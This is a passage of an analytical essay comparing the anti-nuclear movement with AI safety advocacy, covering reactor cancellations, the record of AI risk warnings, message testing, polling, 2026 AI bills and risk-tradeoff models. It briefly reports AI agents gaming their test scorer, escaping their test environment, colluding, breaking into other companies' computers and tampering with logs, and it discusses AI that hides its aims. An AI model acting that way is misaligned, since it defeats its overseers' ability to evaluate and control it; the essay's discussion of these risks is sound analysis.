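Engdahl writes that Anderson funded groups to target nuclear energy, but what is known of Friends of the Earth's early work suggests a broader purpose. Donald Aitken, one of its founders, said the aim was to use environmental law to protect the environment, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Friends of the Earth* (1994). The group campaigned on whales, condors and supersonic aircraft. It also acted against oil interests soon after it formed, winning an injunction against a plan to bury the Alaskan oil pipeline, a project in which Atlantic Richfield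 was a major partner.

By Adams's own account, Brower had also turned against nuclear power before he founded the group. Californians fought a proposed plant at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault, in the early 1960s, and the utility gave it up in 1964. Long before that fight, the bombing of Hiroshima and the fallout from weapons tests had made people afraid of radiation. Anderson's money may have helped the movement grow, but the movement and the fear of radiation already existed.

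In other cases too, competitors opposed nuclear power without creating the fear of it. In the 1960s a coal industry lobby fought federal support for nuclear energy. More recently, the American Petroleum Institute reportedly organized a campaign called "No Nuclear Bailouts" against a bill to help nuclear plants in Pennsylvania. Both disputes were about subsidies, which a competitor can oppose without raising fears of radiation.

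### How much to blame on activists

Activists stopped some plants. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 voters narrowly decided against turning it on. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany's long anti-nuclear movement helped close the reactors there. In these countries N3 is at least partly true.

The claim that activists stopped the building of nuclear plants is mostly false of the United States, the country Andreessen has in mind when he laments that Nixon's 1,000 plants were never built. Even if activists were blamed for all 37 cancellations in which regulation played a part, the six in which a state refused permission, and the eight in which the government's notes mention opponents or California's law, they would account for at most 51 of the 100 cancellations up to 1982. That count is far too high, because utilities also gave other reasons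 for all 37, and some of the rules dealt with real defects.

Activists probably had more influence on what happened afterwards. In 1984 OTA, the technology office of Congress, described nuclear power as an option "that no electric utility would seriously consider". In 1989 GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, named higher costs and strong public opposition as obstacles to a new plant. Without that opposition, a few utilities might have tried again in the 1990s, when electricity use was growing and the surplus of the early 1980s had shrunk. They would still have had to persuade investors to pay for a plant that could take more than ten years to build, when a gas plant took about two.

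## Have AI safety advocates exaggerated, and has AI been blocked?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Sceptics still cite the episode as a false alarm.

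The nuclear comparison holds only if AI safety advocates have exaggerated the danger (N2) and their campaign is stopping the technology (N3). The anti-nuclear movement included both Ernest Sternglass, who blamed reactors for deaths they didn't cause, and Kendall and Ford, who found a real gap in the government's safety case. The AI safety movement's warnings vary in the same way, so it is fairer to score them one at a time than to give a single verdict on the movement.

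### Warnings that went too far

OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2, though it said at the time that it was not sure withholding the model was right. Criminals later used AI for scams and fake images, but with much better models.

Some early warnings about openly released models also went beyond the evidence. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. In 2023, biosecurity researchers including Kevin Esvelt of MIT had volunteers ask Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. A copy without safeguards gave some of them nearly all the key information. But no volunteers tried the task with only a search engine, so the researchers could not tell how much the model had added.

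The RAND Corporation made that comparison in a study published in January 2024, in which teams planned imaginary biological attacks. It found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with chatbots and those of teams with only the internet. The study was small and did not cover later models. Still, anyone who called the open models of 2023 a pandemic risk had little evidence.

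Advocates have also been careless with statistics. In a 2023 talk called *The AI Dilemma*, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. In the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused them of spreading a moral panic. Only about 17% of the researchers contacted for the survey behind this claim had responded, and the question also covered outcomes short of extinction. The larger 2024 survey produced a similar figure, again for extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Harris and Raskin were therefore roughly right about what researchers believe, but they overstated the evidence.

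Prominent advocates also have a poor record of predicting when AI will reach particular abilities. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August 2026, and four had failed. The four came from Geoffrey Hinton (AI would make radiologists obsolete), Elon Musk (AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025), Dario Amodei (AI would write 90% of code) and Sam Altman (AI agents would join the workforce in 2025). All four have warned that AI could cause human extinction. But the site picks the most publicized predictions, which are probably also among the rashest, and these four were about AI's abilities, not its dangers.

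Other warnings are too vague to score. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave humanity "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. No obvious event would prove him right or wrong.

### Warnings that came true

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and five other researchers warned that AI systems might learn to game the measures their designers used to judge them, known as reward hacking. Two years later, Miles Brundage and colleagues warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would make cyberattacks and personalised scams cheaper. AI systems now engage in reward hacking, and AI now makes these attacks and scams cheaper.

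The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 fits the 2016 warning closely, because OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to trick the system that scored their test. The attack also supports the broader claim that capable agents might escape their test environment, work together and tamper with the evidence.

The attack is much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. To cause one, an AI would probably need goals that outlast a single task, the ability to resist shutdown, and a way to kill or overpower billions of people. OpenAI's agents were cheating on a test, and nobody died. Critics who see AI as unreliable software that companies deploy carelessly would also have expected something to go wrong, although the scale of the agents' cooperation is harder to explain as an ordinary software fault.

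Some of the other incidents look more like mistakes than deliberate schemes. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic's Claude gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website.

### What the capability forecasts prove

The AI industry's claims about the speed of progress have been more accurate than the doubts about them, although people who accuse safety advocates of exaggerating often say that the advocates have fallen for industry hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated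 it.

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, so he has a stake in the answer. But his forecasts also underestimated AI progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems.

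How far off the forecasts were depends on which ones are scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was right or fairly close on four tests of AI ability, but 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, Cybench, which measures hacking.

None of this proves that the advocates are right about catastrophe, because that depends on two separate probabilities:

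P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe | superintelligence)

Suppose an advocate and a sceptic both thought in 2024 that there was a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. The advocate put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe at 10%, and the sceptic put it at 0.1%, so their overall estimates were 4% and 0.04%. If rapid progress persuades both to raise the 40% to 80%, their estimates double to 8% and 0.08% but still differ by a factor of 100.

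Faster progress could also affect the second probability, since it leaves less time to develop safeguards. It weakens the argument of anyone who dismissed the danger because superintelligence seemed many decades away, but not that of a sceptic who expected AI to become very capable and remain controllable.

The same distinction applies to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. That is a good reason to take the scenario seriously on the pace of AI, but the events that would test the extinction ending have not happened.

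### The British study of alarming messages

Andrew Ng's main evidence of propaganda is a large British study of which messages alarm people about AI. He does not name the study, but Social Change Lab, a UK organisation that studies protest movements, very probably ran it. Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 in its Manifund bid, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, to test how people respond to warnings about job losses, AI warfare, surveillance, existential risk and other harms. It wanted to give AI safety campaigners and their funders evidence they could use immediately.

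The bid also proposed to learn from earlier campaigns against technologies, including nuclear power. Opponents could cite this as a direct link between the two movements, though campaigners can study how the anti-nuclear movement organised without copying its errors. Social Change Lab's donors over the previous year included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund, but the bid does not say that either paid for this study.

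*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a March 2026 trial of 3,467 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about different harms, then measured how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, with 14 points out of 100. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had found much the same in a test on 1,063 people, in which jobs and children moved people most and existential risk least.

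Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) similarly recommends that campaigners in the United States start with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, move on to the Hugging Face attack, and only then raise future catastrophes.

Supporters of AI test their messages too. The consultancy Teneo tested arguments for AI on 2,004 British adults and found that modest promises, such as shorter hospital waiting times, worked better than grand visions (*Persuasion with Precision*, 2026).

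### When message testing becomes fear-mongering

Testing a message does not make it false. Health departments test anti-smoking advertisements, and this casts no doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Message testing becomes fear-mongering when campaigners choose a claim because it frightens people, without caring whether the evidence supports it. Campaigners report selectively, as the cigarette makers did, if they know that data centres use less water than their audience thinks and deliberately leave that out.

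Campaigners can also be tempted to use fiction. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test in which the most compelling story was a hypothetical one about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The other stories came from news reports. A campaigner who told the hypothetical story without saying it was made up would be misleading people.

Ng's suspicion is strongest when campaigners publicise a harm other than the one that worries them. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, says that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A parent who joins a campaign about chatbots and children might find that its organisers mainly want to stop the development of superintelligence. Sherman is at least open about this approach, but others in the movement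 object to it. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a broad popular campaign would drop the issue of existential risk and lead to bad policy.

The British study also counts against the charge of propaganda in one respect. Warnings about extinction persuade few listeners, so someone who only wanted to frighten the public would have stopped making them by now. People who know this and continue to warn about extinction are probably sincere.

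The effect of a well-tested message is also easy to overestimate. In a later Social Change Lab trial about the right to protest, three of five messages made people more willing to act, but only one changed what they did. That message raised the share of people who clicked through to a petition or a tool for contacting their member of Parliament by two percentage points (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026, *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*).

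### What the public thinks

Americans are uneasy about AI, however skilled the campaigners are. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly.

Polls about extinction give conflicting impressions. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. The surveys asked different questions in different countries. Many people may also agree that extinction is likely when a pollster raises it but otherwise give it little thought.

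In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours concedes that the public does not yet treat AI risk as extremely important. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that about half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42% of 2,055 UK adults surveyed in June 2026 deliberately limited their use, largely because of privacy and security, which are not the fears that advocates of a pause care most about.

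### AI at the end of 2026

Nothing like the nuclear slump has happened to AI so far.

| | US nuclear power, 1974–1978 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Annual orders fell from 28 reactors to 2 | Early in the year, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend over $600 billion, largely on data centres |
| Demand | Utilities kept lowering their forecasts | OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July, sooner than superforecasters had expected |
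| Pace | A plant could take ten years to build | By April, AI could usually complete tasks that take a person three hours, a level most forecasters had expected in December |
| Permission | Every plant needed federal licences | No federal law requires a licence to train or release a model |

The revenue and pace figures come from Todd.

Some laws do bind AI developers. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. In the United States, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counts three state laws aimed at frontier developers. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

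The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House agreement on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the agreement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set further deadlines for January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The agreement is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes.

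Congress may go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so developers may already face more control than the statutes suggest.
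- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

None of the three is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Congress had passed little other AI legislation by the autumn. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

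### The retreat from overriding state laws

When Ng wrote his letter in March 2026, the White House wanted federal rules that would override state limits on AI development. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws.

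This is a rapid change in the direction Ng fears, but campaigners were not its only cause and perhaps not its main one. As with Three Mile Island, the industry's own products did much to weaken its political position. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI. The Hugging Face attack followed in July.

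The campaigners also have far less money than the companies. Transformer writes that Leading the Future, a pro-AI political funding network backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026.

### Data centres and nuclear plants

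Opponents have had more success against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of US projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months.

Like a nuclear plant, a data centre is expensive, needs local permits and can provoke opposition from its neighbours. Many neighbours object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills, whether or not they have an opinion about superintelligence. But some people want to use this opposition to slow AI. Chris Rose, a former Greenpeace campaigner, argues in *A Strategic Opportunity On AI* (2026) for a moratorium on data centre construction because he thinks it would turn AI companies' talk of a pause into a real one. His plan is the closest thing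 in the AI debate to the tactics of the anti-nuclear movement.

Delay does less financial damage to a data centre than it did to a reactor. Under the earlier formula, interest during construction adds 8% to the cost of a data centre built over two years at an 8% rate. A two-year delay raises this to 17%. For a nuclear plant built over twelve years at 12%, interest added 113%. The full cost of delaying a data centre is higher than the interest alone, because the owner also loses revenue while the chips go out of date.

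The bigger difference is that a company can often build a data centre somewhere else. An American utility had to supply its own region, whereas a model can serve users in Ohio from Texas or Norway. Scattered local bans would therefore mostly move AI computing elsewhere, but a national moratorium, or a shortage of electricity in all the places willing to accept data centres, could slow it.

### Could AI still follow the nuclear path?

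The accusers' best reply is that nuclear power looked unstoppable too. Orders for American reactors collapsed within two years of their 1973 peak. Most Americans who had an opinion still favoured nuclear power in those years, and it had more public support than AI has now. Regulators added safety rules gradually, and each could seem reasonable at the time. If AI were now where nuclear power was in 1973, its investment and user numbers would look excellent. By the time anyone could prove that regulation had blocked AI, it might be too late to recover the lost benefits.

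This is a good reason to keep watching, but the nuclear slump began mainly because demand weakened and borrowing became expensive. AI could face the same problems. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger relayed a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, even though the industry's total had beaten outside forecasts. If investors lose confidence just as Congress passes one of the new bills, people will probably blame the bill for a decline that began without it.

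Cancelled data centres alone would therefore be weak evidence that AI has been blocked. The evidence would be stronger if companies abandoned half-built data centres while customers were still waiting, and blamed permits or new rules. It would also be stronger if regulators changed the requirements for models already in training, much as nuclear regulators did for plants under construction, or if the wait between finishing a model and releasing it grew from weeks to years while tests found nothing wrong.

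Researchers could adapt Benson's comparison of nuclear and coal plants to check whether opposition was responsible. If AI data centres became slower and more expensive to build in states with strong anti-AI campaigns, while similar industrial buildings in those states did not, the campaigns would be a likely cause.

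## Does the nuclear lesson apply if AI could cause extinction?

Even if campaigners had caused millions of deaths by stopping nuclear power, it would not follow that governments should leave AI alone. The argument also depends on premise N5, that AI resembles nuclear power in the ways that matter. The obvious difference is that no reactor accident could kill everyone, while many safety advocates believe that AI could.

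### Aaronson's case against certainty

In February 2023 people kept telling the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, that AI companies were gambling with the future of humanity. Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, answered them with an example that he said he thought about constantly. His argument has four steps:

- The activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were right.
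- They were wrong. By making nuclear power ever more expensive, they forced the world to rely on fossil fuels and helped to cause climate change.
- Their certainty was therefore completely misplaced, and future generations will suffer the consequences.
- People should therefore distrust anyone who is confident about how AI will turn out.

Aaronson applies the last step to utopian forecasts as well as frightening ones. He also applies it to his own example, saying that if global warming turned out to be the only thing preventing another ice age, the anti-nuclear activists would have saved civilization after all.

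The historical evidence is weaker than he assumes. American utilities stopped ordering reactors mainly because electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. Activists were overconfident, but so was the government, whose 1975 safety study put the chance of a meltdown far too low.

The conclusion can stand without the history, because detailed forecasts about new technologies usually fail. But it doesn't favour either side, since someone who distrusts confident predictions of extinction should also distrust confident predictions that AI will be safe. Many of the best-known warnings are not confident. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Aaronson's argument works better against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats extinction as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything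 like current methods.

Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for humanity learning the answers to its greatest questions. He says his own might be as high as 2%. Hinton's estimate of the risk is at least five times that. If Aaronson came to believe it, by his own standard he should refuse the bargain, whatever he thought of the anti-nuclear movement.

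### Alexander's reply

In his reply, *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), Scott Alexander accepts the point about nuclear power and adds other cases in which caution did harm, such as the reviews that make it hard to build houses. He thinks trying new technologies is an excellent bet overall, even though some turn out badly. But he also thinks nobody should stake everything on one bet, however good, and that developing a technology that could destroy the world does that.

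The title refers to a rule for gamblers that the scientist John Kelly published in 1956. According to *The Kelly Criterion*, the mathematician Bernoulli had studied bets in isolation, whereas Kelly looked for the best strategy over a series of them. Suppose a gambler bets at even odds, wins with probability *p*, and stakes a fraction *f* of her money each time. A win multiplies her money by 1 + *f*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Kelly's rule is to choose the *f* that maximizes the expected logarithm of her money, which means maximizing

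*p* × ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*)

The maximum is at *f* = 2*p* − 1. With a 75% chance of winning, she should stake half of what she has.

If she starts with $1,000 and follows this rule for ten bets, she will most likely win seven or eight of them and finish with about $2,100 or $6,400, respectively. If she stakes everything each time, a single loss leaves her with nothing. Her chance of winning all ten bets is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%.

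Alexander applies the idea to civilization. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, some will do harm, but everyone can still benefit from the ones that go well. If they try ten technologies that could each kill everyone, at the same odds, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. He accepts tiny risks of extinction, since almost any invention carries some.

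### Does the Kelly rule apply to civilization?

The rule depends on valuing money logarithmically, so that going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much as going from $2,000 to $4,000. A gambler who cared only about the average result would stake everything, because ten all-or-nothing bets produce $57,700 on average and ten half-stake bets produce only $9,300.

*Kelly Bet on Everything* (2020) argues that the logarithm is a good guide to how people value many things, including money and friendship. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* criticizes the usual derivation, in which the gambler plans as though she will win exactly the expected number of bets. Most runs come close to that number, but the best plan for a typical run may not be the best plan overall.

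The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if extinction counts as zero and the logarithm is applied strictly, no benefit could justify even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction. Alexander accepts risks that small, so he must be using some other standard to decide when a risk is too large.

Economists treat the same question as a matter of degree. They use a number called risk aversion to measure how quickly extra wealth loses its value as a person gets richer. It equals 1 for someone who values each doubling of wealth equally. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which faster growth from AI gradually raises the danger of extinction. If risk aversion is above 1, an ideal planner tolerates very little of this danger, however fast the growth. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and faster growth raises the tolerance further. Two people who agree on all the facts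 could therefore disagree about AI because one values extra wealth slightly more than the other.

Refusing to build AI is also risky, because people would remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence might reduce. This weakens Alexander's analogy of a gambler who can walk away with her money. However, unlike extinction, a government's decision to wait can usually be reversed.

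AI developers could also split the gamble into small bets, which works only if each loss is small. Chess programs, image generators and chatbots were separate bets, and people saw how each one turned out before making the next. A Kelly bettor would approve of this approach and raise the stakes as the wins accumulated. But Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that a small risk of ruin can look reasonable every time someone takes it and still eventually lead to ruin. If each new generation of AI models carried a 1% chance of extinction, the chance over 50 generations would be about 40%.

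Opponents of nuclear power also thought their case was special. Some feared that civilian reactors would spread nuclear weapons and lead to a war that ended civilization, so they too could have accused the industry of risking everything.

Taleb and colleagues try to specify in advance which risks call for the precautionary principle. They would apply it decisively only where the harm could be global and irreversible, and they treat such ruin as an infinite loss. Andreessen claims people invented the principle to stop civilian nuclear power, but Taleb and colleagues call the harm from nuclear energy "comparatively limited and better characterized". They wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops instead.

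Twelve years later, those crops have not caused a global disaster. By Taleb and colleagues' reasoning, this proves little, because evidence of ruin always arrives too late to be useful. But if a good safety record cannot show that a technology is safe, a mistaken fear of it could last forever. Anyone who treats AI as a special case therefore needs a reason that would not apply to every frightening invention. One such reason is that AI agents have already broken into other companies' computers and tried to tamper with logs, while a reactor cannot copy itself to another site or work against its operators. This makes AI different in kind from a reactor, though it does not show how likely extinction is.

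### What a year's delay would have to achieve

A simpler calculation needs neither logarithms nor infinite costs. Let *D* be the number of lives lost because a technology arrives a year late, and *L* the number that a catastrophe would cost. If the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δ*p*, it saves lives on balance when

Δ*p* > *D* / *L*

Suppose, for illustration, that delaying advanced AI by a year would cause 10 million deaths because cures would arrive later, and that extinction would kill 8 billion people. The delay would reduce expected deaths only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points, or 1 in 800 (10 million / 8 billion).

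Based on European data, each large nuclear reactor that replaces coal saves roughly 170 lives a year. Delaying a programme of 100 such reactors by a year would therefore lead to about 17,000 deaths. The table compares this figure with two estimates of the deaths from Chernobyl.

| Illustrative case | Cost of a year's delay | Cost of the catastrophe | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.125 percentage points |
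| AI, if it would prevent every death | 62 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.78 percentage points |
| Reactors, Cardis and colleagues' estimate | 17,000 lives | 16,000 lives | More than 100 points (impossible) |
| Reactors, Greenpeace's estimate | 17,000 lives | 93,000 lives | 18 percentage points |

With the lower estimate, delaying the reactors could not save lives overall, even if an accident were certain and the delay prevented it. Delay could save lives overall with Greenpeace's estimate, but only if it removed more than half of the danger. At the historical rate of two very large releases in 20,000 reactor-years, 100 reactors would have about a one in three chance of such an accident over 40 years. The calculation leaves out evacuations, ruined land and weapons, and including a risk of nuclear war could change the answer.

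The threshold for AI looks easy to reach, but nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether a delay would reach it. If the risk of extinction is 20%, a year of safety work has to remove only 1/160 of it to justify a year's delay. If the risk is 1%, the work has to remove an eighth. If it is 0.1%, even removing all of it would not justify the delay. The forecasters' disagreement about extinction is therefore large enough to change the conclusion, whereas tripling or quadrupling the death toll from a reactor accident usually would not change it.

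The effect of the delay matters as much as the size of the risk. A one-year delay could easily pass the test if researchers used it to learn how to control AI. But if development moved to a more reckless company or country during that year, the delay would raise the risk and do harm, even if the chance of extinction were 50%.

Delays can also last longer than planned. American utilities went almost thirty years without ordering a reactor. On the same illustrative assumptions, a thirty-year halt to AI would lead to 300 million deaths and would have to cut the risk of extinction by 3.75 percentage points to offset them.

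All these figures count only people alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that if the number of future lives matters, almost any delay that reduces existential risk is worth it. He calculated that cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and humanity could eventually settle them. At that rate, a one-year delay would be justified if it cut the risk by one part in a billion.

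Nobody can measure an effect that small, so this doesn't settle the matter in favour of caution. By the same reasoning, a delay that raised the risk by one part in a billion would be just as clearly wrong. Counting future people makes the losses from waiting almost irrelevant, but it doesn't show whether waiting makes extinction less likely.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom has since worked out what follows if only existing people count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and disease, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence (one that acts as its makers intend) could prevent most of these deaths.

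His simplest model compares an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence with 1,400 years if it succeeds. The second figure assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but the result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

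Maximising average lifespan can also mean accepting a gamble that most people would refuse. Even if there is a 97% chance that everyone dies at once, a 3% chance of a very long life makes up for it in the average. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and his later models account for this reluctance. They also allow safety to improve over time. The best delay is then usually between zero and a few years, and it is longer when the initial risk is high. A short delay is best if safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting longer adds little safety.

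In many of these models, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before releasing it widely. Bostrom expects researchers to make their fastest progress on safety once they can study the real system. Nuclear history gives this some support. The emergency cooling tests that alarmed critics used a mock-up without nuclear fuel, and later tests on a working reactor were more reassuring. But an AI system, unlike a reactor, could deceive the engineers testing it.

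*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* supports the milder conclusion that a risk of a few percent might be a rational gamble for humanity, though it calls any such estimate very speculative. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If so, the executives who decide when to release a system may want to release it sooner than is best for everyone else.

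In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of leaving out most of what people care about. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, and he thinks the average person would be appalled if offered a thousand-year life in exchange for a serious chance of an AI apocalypse. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he suggests asking for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

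Bostrom's comparison of AI development to surgery has a serious flaw, because patients choose their own surgery but people in most countries have no say over what an AI company in California builds. Austrians, by contrast, were able to vote on whether to start the reactor at Zwentendorf. Bostrom does say that his results do not imply any particular policy, because he left out future generations and because real pauses can go wrong.

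Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire overlaps with the complaints about nuclear regulation. Compliance could crowd out work on the real dangers, and a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. Other items on the list have no close parallel in nuclear power. If computer chips kept improving during a pause, for example, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended, leaving people less time to adapt. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so the list shows only that a pause could increase the danger.

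### How nuclear power and AI differ

The nuclear industry became safer by learning from its accidents. AI developers can also learn from failures like the Hugging Face attack. But they could not learn from an extinction, so trial and error is safe only if smaller accidents come first and people recognize what they mean. Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims and abilities, in which case the smaller accidents might never come.

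Some nuclear damage lasts for generations, as around Chernobyl, but people can leave the area and a government can shut down its remaining reactors. A company can also withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but not one it has published for anyone to download, because it cannot get the copies back.

A nuclear plant is also easy to see. It takes years to build, its location is known, and instruments can detect a radiation leak. Data centres are visible too, but an inspector cannot tell from outside what the computers are doing. New AI models appear every few months, so if a regulator spent as long on each one as nuclear regulators spend on a reactor, users would have abandoned the model before the review ended. That speed makes slow regulation more harmful, and it also gives everyone less time to notice a danger.

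These differences mostly favour more caution with AI than with nuclear power, but AI's potential benefits favour less. Nuclear plants produce electricity, which people can also get from wind, gas or coal. AI could speed up medicine, science and most kinds of work, and some of its uses may have no good substitute. A country that blocked AI might therefore lose more than the countries that gave up nuclear power did. It could avoid part of that loss by restricting only the most capable new systems, because people could keep using existing AI.

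N5 is therefore partly true. Overcautious rules on AI, like those on nuclear power, could lead to many deaths, and that remains true even though AI might cause extinction. But the safety record of reactors is no evidence that people can control a superintelligence, so Andreessen and Ng need other evidence for that claim.

### What an imperfect comparison can teach

Researchers have found uses for the nuclear comparison that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be equally dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons, arms races and treaties, while a smaller, newer group covers power plant regulation.

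Hatz finds that the comparison gives researchers a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry. One proposal adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Rival states would not try to dominate the world with superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's AI systems.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. An AI treaty that locked in one country's advantage might fail for the same reason. Inspectors can track uranium, but AI software is easy to copy and hide, so several researchers suggest controlling advanced computer chips instead.

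Finally, the nuclear precedent makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss. In the 1940s, governments seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work. That plan failed, but because governments took it seriously, a similar proposal for AI is not absurd.

Nobody in these examples uses nuclear history to infer how dangerous AI is. The anti-nuclear accusation does depend on that kind of inference, that fear of AI is exaggerated because fear of reactors was. That requires AI to resemble nuclear technology much more closely, and the work Hatz reviews gives good reasons to doubt that it does. Nuclear technology began under state control, while private companies lead in AI, and no event has united governments about the danger of AI as the bombing of Hiroshima did about nuclear weapons. Some of the researchers also point out that nuclear history is a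 single case that nobody can rerun to see what a different policy would have done.

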